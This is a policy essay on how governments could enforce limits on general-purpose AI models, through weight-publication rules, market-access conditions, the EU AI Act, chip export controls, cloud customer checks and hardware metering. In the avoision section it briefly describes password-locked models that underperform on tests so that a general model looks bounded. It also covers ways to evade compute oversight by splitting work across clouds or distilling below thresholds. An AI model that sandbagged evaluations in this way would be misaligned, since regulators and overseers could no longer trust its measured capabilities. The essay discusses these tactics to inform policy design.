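How much a developer would lose by releasing weights for free depends on which customers it still has under the rule. A developer that could no longer sell at home but still had customers in many other countries would undercut its sales there, while one about to lose its whole business would have much less to lose. The temptation to release weights would be greatest between the passage of a broad ban and the day it took effect, when a failing company could still lawfully publish models it had already trained. Legislators could reduce this risk by making the limits on publication take effect immediately.

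Publishing a model's weights would not exempt a developer from a training licence like ControlAI's either, because a company that trained a large model at home without a licence would have broken the law before it had any weights to publish. A rule that covered only deployment would be easier to avoid if it defined deployment as selling a service. SB 1047 avoided this by covering any model made available for "foreseeably public" use, which would include posting the weights online. To avoid a well-drafted rule, a domestic developer would have to train abroad as well as publish the weights, so it would bear all the costs of relocation and lose most of its revenue.

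Foreign developers are therefore a much more likely source of forbidden weights than domestic ones trying to escape the rule. Whether they keep publishing depends partly on their governments. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that China supports open weights partly to make up for its shortage of compute. They also see Beijing moving towards a system in which developers freely release basic models, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. If Beijing did this, open weights could weaken an American rule much less, at least at the frontier, but Americans would be relying on a security review that Beijing designed for its own purposes.

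### Who can still enforce the rule after a release

Once a foreign developer has published its weights, a government can still regulate the organisations that help people get them or use them.

Public procurement is the easiest place to start, because a government can decide what it buys without regulating anyone else. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors, with no general ban as of October. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. Such a ban could influence companies that want government contracts, but a delivery company with no federal business could ignore it.

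A rule for business users would reach much further. ControlAI's ban already covers anyone who deploys a system without a safety case, which on its face would include Airbnb running Qwen. Large companies have assets to lose and usually comply with the law. They also keep records, and DoorDash could tell Congress which families of models it used. The rule would be weakest for products bought from other companies, as the delay in identifying the model behind Composer 2 shows. The chairmen recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a milder plan to make companies post this information on their websites. Disclosure might embarrass Airbnb into switching models, but it would not require any company to do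 so.

Hosting sites can make a forbidden model harder to find. A regulator could order Hugging Face to take it down, and the site could automatically block identical files. That block would miss fine-tuned versions, however, and Luong counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen alone. Removing a model also does nothing about copies people have already downloaded or can get from a site in another country. A takedown would work best in the first few hours, when the regulator might not yet know what the model can do.

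Cloud companies matter more for the largest models, because most users would have to rent the chips. A regulator could forbid a cloud company from offering a listed model as a service, and Airbnb's reliance on infrastructure in the United States shows that this would affect real users. Cloud companies would find it harder to tell what a customer is running on a rented machine without inspecting the customer's work. Checks on customers help with very large orders but would miss anyone who runs a small model on a few chips, owns their chips, or rents them abroad.

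None of this fits well with current American policy. The House chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. A strict bounded-operation rule would probably make the most capable of those American models unlawful too.

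Rules on users, hosts and cloud companies could greatly reduce the commercial use of foreign weights, and with it the risk of accidents in widely used products. They would reduce deliberate misuse much less, since an attacker has no reason to disclose the model they use in a bill of materials. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that, in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions using an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on South Korean companies using DeepSeek would not have stopped that attacker.

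## Using access to the market as leverage

A government that has no authority over a developer's data centres can still refuse to let the developer sell to its residents. Senator Wiener relied on this when he told Lofgren that SB 1047 would apply to anyone doing business in California. The threat doesn't affect people who download free weights, but it gives a government some influence over any company with paying customers in its territory. The influence depends mostly on the size of the market compared with what the developer would lose by bounding its model.

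### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two forms of it. In a de facto effect, companies sell EU-compliant products in other countries because this is more profitable than making a second version. In a de jure effect, other governments copy the law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had both effects. One study found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans the GDPR rights to erase their data and to take it to another service. Countries including Japan and Argentina adopted similar rules.

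Siegmann and Anderljung give five conditions that make a de facto effect more likely in AI:

- The market is large, and a few multinational companies serve most of it.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The regulator has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if the rules make products somewhat worse or more expensive.
- Keeping two versions costs a lot compared with selling the compliant one everywhere.

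The cost of keeping two versions of a product depends on how early in production they diverge, a split Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. Tesla forked late when it used a software update to restrict Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A developer that bounds a model with filters can similarly apply them only where the rule requires. But if it has to remove all the chemistry from the training data, it must fork before training and pay for a second training run.

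Siegmann and Anderljung thought that some requirements for general-purpose models might spread, but that prohibitions generally would not, because a prohibition aims to remove a product from the EU market. A bounded-operation rule that no leading general-purpose model could satisfy would be a prohibition. They also thought a de facto effect was less likely to reach China, because its big technology companies mostly sold at home or already had separate products for foreigners.

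### One version, two versions or none

A simple calculation shows what a developer would do under different rules. Suppose a general model is worth G to its developer worldwide and a bounded one is worth B. The jurisdiction with the rule makes up a share s of the world market, and keeping two versions costs D. The developer has three options:

- **Comply everywhere:** B
- **Keep two versions:** sB + (1 − s)G − D
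- **Leave the market:** (1 − s)G

With the invented values G = 100, B = 60, s = 25% and D = 5, complying everywhere is worth 60, keeping two versions is worth 85, and leaving is worth 75. The developer therefore sells the bounded model in the jurisdiction and the general one everywhere else, and general-purpose development continues.

A sale condition applies only to products sold in the jurisdiction. A conduct condition is tougher, because it bars a developer from the market unless it follows the rule everywhere it operates. American procurement law has a precedent for conduct conditions. Since 2020 the federal government has generally refused contracts to companies that use certain Huawei or ZTE equipment, even in work unrelated to the contract.

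A conduct condition removes the option worth 85, so the developer must choose between complying, worth 60, and leaving, worth 75, and it leaves. It would comply only if B were greater than (1 − s)G, or equivalently if s were greater than 1 − B/G. The jurisdiction's share of the world market would therefore have to be larger than the fraction of the model's worldwide value that the bounds destroy, which is 40% in this example.

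The next table keeps the other numbers the same and changes only the value of the bounded model.

| | B = 95 | B = 60 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | 95 | 60 | 10 |
| Keep two versions | 93.75 | 85 | 72.5 |
| Leave the market | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Market share that a conduct condition needs | 5% | 40% | 90% |

When bounds remove little of what customers pay for (B = 95), the developer complies everywhere even under a sale condition, which is the Brussels effect. When they remove nearly all of it (B = 10), the developer leaves under either condition. B might be close to G if a regulator accepted control arguments, and very low if it required dangerous abilities to be absent.

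Early forking does not keep a developer in the market under a strict rule. If B is 60 and the second version costs more than 15, keeping two versions and complying everywhere are both worse than leaving, so the developer leaves. Siegmann and Anderljung are right that early forking favours a single global version, but only for a company that has already decided to stay.

The calculation leaves out competitors. Outside the jurisdiction, a bounded model would have to compete with general models from companies that did not comply. If this competition reduced the bounded model's value abroad by a third, the share of the market the jurisdiction needs would rise from 40% to 50%.

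It also leaves out the cost of moving, which a domestic developer would pay if the rule covered development as well as sales. In the example, that developer would comply with a conduct condition if the move cost more than 15. Market access therefore gives a country more leverage over its own companies than over foreign ones, so it works better against relocation than against substitution.

### How large real markets are

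Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at about 20% based on 2021 spending, 22% based on its share of the software market, and 15% based on its share of world economic output. They concluded that the true figure was probably at least 15%. An EU conduct condition could therefore work only if bounds cost developers less than roughly 15% to 22% of a model's worldwide value.

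The United States produces about 26% of the world's economic output at market prices, California about 4% and Britain about 3%. Output is only a rough proxy for AI sales, and a developer cares about its own revenue. An American company may well earn more than a quarter of its revenue at home. California produces about 14% of American output, so a developer that sold only to Americans would have more at stake there than the state's 4% share of world output suggests.

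These figures make Wiener's confidence easier to assess. SB 1047's duties did not depend on where a developer sold its model, so the bill worked more like a conduct condition than a sale condition. California's market was probably large enough to make such a condition work, because few developers would lose as much as 4% of their worldwide value by taking reasonable care. It would give California very little leverage for a rule that removed much of what a general-purpose model can do. Britain would have even less leverage for ControlAI's draft bill.

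Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that the United States and the EU together account for more than half of AI spending. That would be enough to meet the 40% threshold in the example, which neither would reach alone.

### Meta's multimodal models

The best-known case of an AI developer withholding a model from a large market began in July 2024. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta would release a multimodal Llama model, but not in the EU. The model could work with images, video and audio as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

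Lofgren gave this example a few weeks later when she warned that companies might not release models in California. But the dispute was about privacy law, not AI safety. Meta wanted to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts by Europeans, and regulators had told it to pause. It still planned to launch the model in Britain, which has a nearly identical privacy law, and a representative complained that EU regulators took much longer than others to interpret the rules. By Meta's own account, the strictness of the law mattered less than uncertainty about how it would be interpreted. Meta also went on offering text-only models in the EU.

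The withdrawal was also narrower than it sounded. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denied a licence for the multimodal models to people living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but exempted end users of products that contained the models. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a business based outside the EU could use developers in its EU offices to build such a product and could sell it to Europeans. An American company could therefore build on the models in Paris and sell the product there, while a start-up based in Paris could not build on them.

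This gave European companies a reason to move their headquarters, even though the law that started the dispute applied to Meta. It also gave Europeans little protection from any risks the model posed.

Meta and the regulators later settled much of the disagreement. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how Ireland's regulator, which leads on Meta for the EU, secured a pause in training that lasted nearly a year. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way for users to object, and filters on the model's output. According to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), Meta changed the terms of its paid model service in July 2026 to remove the ban on EU developers using multimodal models. Its FAQ still lists the restriction for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4.

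Market access therefore gave European regulators influence over how Meta used Europeans' data, but it did not stop Meta from building multimodal models or releasing them elsewhere in the meantime.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy got faster results with a much smaller market, about 2% of world output. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, Garante privacy, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority's *ChatGPT* notice of 12 April set out the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, correct or erase false statements about them, and ask users in Italy to declare that they were adults. It also had to plan an age-verification system and run a public information campaign.

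ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). Some of the changes also applied outside Italy. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists a form that let all European users keep their conversations out of training data. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI also gave some of the new information to users outside Europe.

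In November 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the court based its ruling almost entirely on one procedural point. Cross-Border Data Forum nevertheless credits the original order with concrete improvements to the product. OpenAI made those improvements more than a year before the fine, to get back into the Italian market.

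Italy's order worked because it required little of OpenAI. The company could comply by adding notices, forms and an age gate, all late changes that could be made for Italy alone, without making ChatGPT less capable. If Italy had instead demanded proof that the model could not help with a cyberattack, OpenAI would probably have stayed out of Italy and carried on elsewhere.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did stay out of Italy. The country's data protection authority banned its service for failing to engage with the GDPR, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. The ban has not stopped DeepSeek from developing models, and Italians can still download its weights.

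OpenAI's case also shows how a company can change which regulator oversees it without leaving a market. Under the GDPR, the authority in the EU country where a company has its main establishment usually leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, which made Ireland's regulator the natural lead for continuing cases. PPC Land argues that this system gives companies an incentive to choose where in the EU they establish themselves. A bloc that adopted a bounded-operation rule would do better to enforce it centrally.

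### How developers have responded to the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy*). It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the output is used in the EU.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These are mostly conditions for selling in the EU, since a company that meets them for its European model may sell a different one elsewhere.

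As the British government noted, developers have mostly stayed in the EU despite the transparency requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it remained subject to the Act and stayed in the EU.

Language models have been slower to arrive in Europe, although not necessarily because of the AI Act. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports on research that attributes the delays to privacy rules. A company that releases a model late loses some sales, but far fewer than if it gave up the market.

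In September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 without announcing whether it would publish the weights. The Act treats open-weight models more leniently, but its open-source exemption does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Publishing the weights of such a model would therefore not free Meta from the duties that apply to systemic risk.

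Developers who stay in the EU market under the AI Act might not stay under a bounded-operation rule. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. The first figure is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, and even the second is far less serious than losing the right to sell its main product. The Act's general-purpose duties require developers to assess and reduce risks, but not to prove an upper bound on what a model can do.

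Fines that are large enough for the AI Act might also be too small for a stricter rule. The Act's highest fine, for prohibited uses of AI, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If the developer in the earlier example ignored a sale condition, sold the general model everywhere and paid a fine of 7, it would keep 93, which is more than it could get from any of the lawful options. To enforce a strict rule, a regulator would need to impose fines repeatedly or order the model off the market. The Commission already has the power to order general-purpose models off the EU market.

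### Keeping the market without following the rule

Yew and colleagues study a cheaper alternative to leaving that they call "avoision", in which a company obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar traits that were not legally "genetically modified".

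They describe three ways of doing this under the AI Act. A company can argue that its system falls outside the law's scope, claim an exemption, or get its system into a category with lighter duties. Few examples have come to light because the Act is so new, and courts may reject some of these tactics. But several would also threaten a bounded-operation rule:

- **Putting a person in between.** A company runs its model abroad, and an employee there uses the output to make a decision that affects Europeans. The company can then argue that only the human decision entered the EU. The Act's preamble tries to prevent this by covering output intended for use in the EU.
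- **Moving the servers.** Google once argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that the photographs came from Illinois residents.
- **Underperforming on tests.** Researchers have trained versions of GPT-4 and Claude whose test scores depended on whether the prompt contained a password. A developer could use this method to make a general model look bounded.
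- **Staying under a compute threshold.** A company can distil a large model into a smaller one that performs nearly as well but falls below 10^25 FLOP.

ControlAI's ban on unbounded systems has no compute threshold, so distillation would not get around it. Hidden abilities are a more serious problem, because the rule depends on evidence about what a model can do. Volkswagen similarly hid its cars' true emissions from regulators for years, and exhaust is much easier to measure than a model's capabilities.

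Avoision adds a fourth option to the earlier calculation, worth G minus the cost of lawyers, engineering and the risk of punishment. If that cost is below 15, avoision is worth more than keeping two versions. A stricter rule makes avoision more attractive, because the developer gives up more by complying.

For ControlAI's purposes, the most important gap is models that nobody sells. A developer could train a general model, use it privately to write software and design its successor, and sell only bounded products. A condition on sales would not cover the private model. The AI Act exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development, and Yew and colleagues point out that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. They also warn that data and models from exempt research could leak into products.

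A conduct condition would cover the private model in principle, but a regulator would have to discover the model first. The regulator could make inspections a condition of market access, though a foreign company might refuse or hide the training run, and its own government might object. The condition could also drive domestic research abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that if the AI Act covered research directly, some of it would probably leave the EU.

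### What an American state can demand

American states face an additional constraint. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce hardly any, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The pork producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that argument, including the four who dissented in part.

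The decision helps a state that wants to impose a sale condition, even one about how a company trained its model in another state. But the pork law applied only to meat sold in California, so a farmer could still use small pens for pigs whose meat went to Texas. A conduct condition would be like banning the farmer from selling any pork in California because of the pork they sold in Texas.

The Court did not decide whether a state could go that far. It distinguished the pork law from one that directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. A developer with customers in California has a connection, so it's hard to predict how a court would rule.

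Six of the nine justices also accepted that courts could strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits. A rule that made the leading general-purpose models unsaleable would burden commerce much more than one requiring larger pens for pigs, but preventing mass casualties would also be a much bigger benefit. These limits do not apply to the federal government. Congress could impose a conduct condition nationwide, or override a state that tried to impose one.

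### Withdrawal and escape

When Lofgren warned about SB 1047, she treated incorporating elsewhere and withholding models from California as versions of the same problem. But they have very different effects on the people the law is meant to protect. If a company escapes the rule by incorporating elsewhere, it keeps selling the forbidden model to residents, which it no longer does if it withdraws from the state.

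If a developer withdraws a general-purpose model from a country, residents will suffer less from its faults, such as giving dangerous medical advice or deleting users' files. Casual criminals there will also find the model harder to use, though some will get around the block by disguising their location. A government might reasonably count this as a partial success, even if the developer carries on abroad.

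Residents also lose the model's benefits, including help finding and fixing weaknesses in their software. They remain exposed to attacks from countries where the model is still available. And as the Llama licence showed, a developer can withhold a model from a region's companies while allowing foreign companies to sell products containing it there.

Withdrawal could slow the developer down a little by shrinking its research budget. In the earlier example, leaving the market reduces the value of its model by 25%, compared with 15% if it keeps two versions. If its research budget fell in proportion, investors might make up the difference, particularly if they expected the law to change. ControlAI considers superintelligence a threat whoever builds it, and any such delay would be almost the only protection against it that residents got from the withdrawal.

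## Controlling chips and cloud computing

A developer that gives up a country's customers still needs chips, and a few countries control the supply. If those countries refused to supply developers that moved to escape a bounded-operation rule, the refusal would hurt even companies that keep their models private and so would not be affected by a condition on sales.

### From lithography machines to rented chips

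Chip production depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. The Dutch government controls where ASML may export them and has never let one go to China. The United States also has some control over these exports because the machines contain American parts. American and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment in a chip factory. The United States already required licences to export chipmaking equipment to China and Macau, and in 2023 it extended the requirement to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

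American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply much of the memory. Taiwan and South Korea could restrict exports themselves, but the United States can often act without them. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain foreign-made items if their makers used American technology or equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the version of this rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

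The finished chips go into data centres, which need land, permits and electricity from the host country. Cloud companies rent out many of these chips.

| Step | Governments with the most power | What they could deny | When a relocated developer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands, United States, Japan | Machines, parts and servicing for chip factories | After years |
| Chip design | United States | Finished chips and the software that runs them | At its next large purchase |
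| Fabrication and memory | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Production of chips the developer designed itself | When its stock runs short |
| Data centres | Host country | Permits, land and grid connections | Before a new site opens |
| Cloud rental | Host country, the cloud company's home country, United States | Rented chips | Within days |

A ban on lithography machines would hardly affect the developer at first, because it buys finished chips rather than the machines that make them. Later, the ban would stop the developer's new host country from building its own chip supply. To stop a training run next month, a government would have to restrict chip sales or cloud rental.

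### The November 2026 rule on remote access

American export controls work mainly through licences. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. For some chips and destinations the bureau presumes it will refuse, and for others it decides case by case. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

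Under these licences, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in another country. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported that Moonshot was looking to rent Nvidia chips from smaller European cloud companies, which American law did not then forbid. *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware) added that Moonshot mainly wanted capacity to serve its users but had also asked about training clusters.

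The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, was meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order, but it covers ordinary AI chips.

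"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's lawyers explain that data centres count together if their operators link them to work as a unit. The requirement also applies if a data centre switches to Chinese customers after receiving the chips. It still applies if a supplier puts an American chip into a mostly foreign machine, because there is no minimum share of American content.

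The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

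### The expected effect on Moonshot

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its rival Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. One source also blamed American companies' defences against distillation for part of the delay.

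Suppose, very roughly, that doubling the interval halves home-grown progress. In the earlier equation for the American lead, cutting a rival's home-grown speed from 40% to 20% would delay its catching up with stopped American developers from 4.6 months to 6.9, if it still learned from the leader as readily as before. After a year, the rival would be one month ahead instead of three. Controls like these would reduce leakage under a strict bounded-operation rule, but they would not preserve the American lead.

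The estimate could easily be too high. Anonymous sources at a company that wants chips have some reason to exaggerate the harm of going without them. The bureau may also grant licences, and data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days to get one, so the full effect won't be visible before mid-February 2027.

### Smuggling

Chinese companies may also be getting chips illegally. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. The older controls did not clearly cover this kind of remote access, so counting it as smuggling would overestimate the amount of smuggling.

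The bureau's list of five risky countries shows that officials take diversion seriously, but not how many chips get through. Some indirect evidence suggests that smuggled chips do not meet Chinese demand. In November, users of DeepSeek's free service reported daily caps and limits on message length. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, attributes these limits to a shortage of computing power. Moonshot also presumably wouldn't expect its releases to take twice as long if it could easily replace its rented chips with smuggled ones.

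A developer that moved abroad to avoid a safety rule would find it easier to get chips than Chinese buyers do, at least at first. It could buy them lawfully in a friendly country unless the controls changed. Even then, it would have suppliers and partners who already knew it. Smuggling enough chips for a frontier training run is difficult because tens of thousands of chips need a large building and a great deal of electricity, which makes them much harder to hide than a few hundred.

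### What a cloud company knows about its customers

Governments can also enlist cloud companies. Heim and colleagues propose that these companies keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks already do something similar to prevent money laundering. Under a bounded-operation rule, a customer that wanted to rent enough chips for a frontier training run would have to identify itself and show a licence before the run started.

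Cloud companies already have much of the necessary information. They know who pays the bill, how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so they can calculate an upper limit on the operations performed. Heim and colleagues think the companies could probably also distinguish a large training run from a model answering users' questions, using technical data that doesn't reveal the customer's code.

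Cloud companies cannot currently check what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A cloud company could therefore confirm that a developer had a licence for a training run of a given size, but not that the resulting model was bounded, so someone else would have to judge the safety case. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

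A developer could try to evade the checks by dividing its work among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a modest order. Regulators could catch this by combining the companies' records, but only if the companies were in countries willing to share them. A developer that owned its data centre would have no cloud company to report it, so the law would have to treat the owner as its own provider. Heim and colleagues want internal use covered for this reason.

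The US government has tried such checks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training very capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The bureau's January 2026 chip rule revived part of the idea. According to the Federal Register filing, applicants must list remote users with ties to China and several other countries, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised access. An independent laboratory must also check the technical capabilities of the chips in every shipment before it leaves the United States. ControlAI's compute licence would extend customer checks to much smaller sites.

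### Chips that report their location or meter their use

Paperwork is little use once somebody has moved the chips, so some people want controls built into the hardware. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* points out that many phones already contain security features that accept only approved software and make a stolen phone useless. AI chips could use similar features to tie them to a licence.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server could send it a random number. The chip would sign the number with a key that only it holds and send it back, and the server would time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make a chip in Shenzhen seem close to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

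Location checks would help against smuggling but not against remote access, because a company in Beijing could use a chip over the internet while the check correctly showed the chip in Malaysia. Metering addresses remote access better. The chip would run only for a licensed amount of time or number of operations, after which its user would need new permission. A regulator could stop a relocated developer's work by withholding that permission, wherever the chips were.

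Aguirre also describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Someone could own 50,000 such chips and still be unable to combine them for one training run. In "attested training", the hardware would produce cryptographic proof of which code and data, and how much compute, went into a model. This proof could eventually supply some of the evidence for a safety case, particularly one based on leaving hazardous material out of the training data.

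Aguirre thinks that current AI chips already have the hardware needed for a first version of the controls, but someone would still have to write the software, activate it and keep it secure against owners who can physically open the chip. Older chips without the controls would stay in use for years. Buyers might also dislike needing a foreign government's permission to run their own data centres, which would give them a reason to buy Chinese chips. This is a larger problem for metering than for location checks, because metering can also be used to shut chips down.

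### Aiming the controls at a developer that leaves

Current American chip controls would do little to stop an American developer from leaving, because they depend mostly on a company's nationality. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips even if it operates in another country. A company that moved from San Francisco to Toronto would have no Chinese parent, so it would not need that licence.

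The November rule may make it easier for American developers to train abroad. They are exempt from the new licences for Malaysia and the other four countries, and The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. If the United States banned the training of unbounded models at home, an American developer could look for space in data centres that Chinese companies had just left.

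To use export controls against such a developer, the government would need to change at least three things:

- **The trigger.** Suppliers would need a licence whenever they knew that chips would train or run a general model without an approved safety case, whatever the developer's nationality. The November rule already depends on what a supplier knows about the use of its chips, so this would be a new use for an existing method.
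- **The destinations.** The controls would have to cover friendly countries, where a relocating developer would most likely go, and the exemption for American companies would have to end.
- **The definition of the company.** A developer could transfer its staff and technology to a new foreign company. American tax law already treats some companies that reincorporate abroad as American if mostly the same shareholders own them, and an export rule could do likewise.

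The government could probably justify the change on national security grounds, at least for the worst risks. The bureau defends its November rule partly by warning that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction, which is also a standard reason for bounding AI. An ordinary consumer-safety rule would be harder to present this way.

The United States has come close to tying access to chips to safety before. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes how the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 aimed to give large clusters of chips to places and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. Industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally repealed it. Those measures were also meant to keep American AI away from hostile users, so they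 fell well short of requiring a developer to show what its model could not do.

Even a redesigned control could not bring back chips that a developer had already taken abroad. The November rule is meant to address this by requiring a new licence when a data centre changes its use, but a foreign owner could ignore it and accept the loss of future supplies. Since better chips come out every year or two, that loss would be serious for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but much less so for one content with last year's capabilities.

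### How a compute threshold ages

Compute controls weaken as developers learn to do more with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the number needed after *t* years is:

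C(t) = 10^26 / 6^t

After a year, this comes to about 1.7 × 10^25. It falls below 10^25, the threshold in ControlAI's training licence and the EU's AI Act, after about 15 months, when 6^t reaches 10. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold a year, which gives regulators more time.

| Time from now | FLOP needed if efficiency triples each year | FLOP needed if it improves sixfold each year |
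|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Falls below 10^25 | After 25 months | After 15 months |

Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that operations per dollar increase about 1.3-fold a year. Together with a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, that would cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 7.8 a year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $13 million a year later and $1.6 million the year after.

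The November rule's limit of about 760 H100s would become less effective in the same way. Running at 40% of their top speed, a realistic rate for training, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains, they could reach the same capability in about three and a half months. A company could then train a model that today requires a frontier developer's cluster in one modest data centre, without a licence.

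Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 1047's threshold was 10^26, so the bill would have missed most of that year's models from Anthropic, one of the three leading American developers. Forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that the operation counts include the later stages of training, and calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute.

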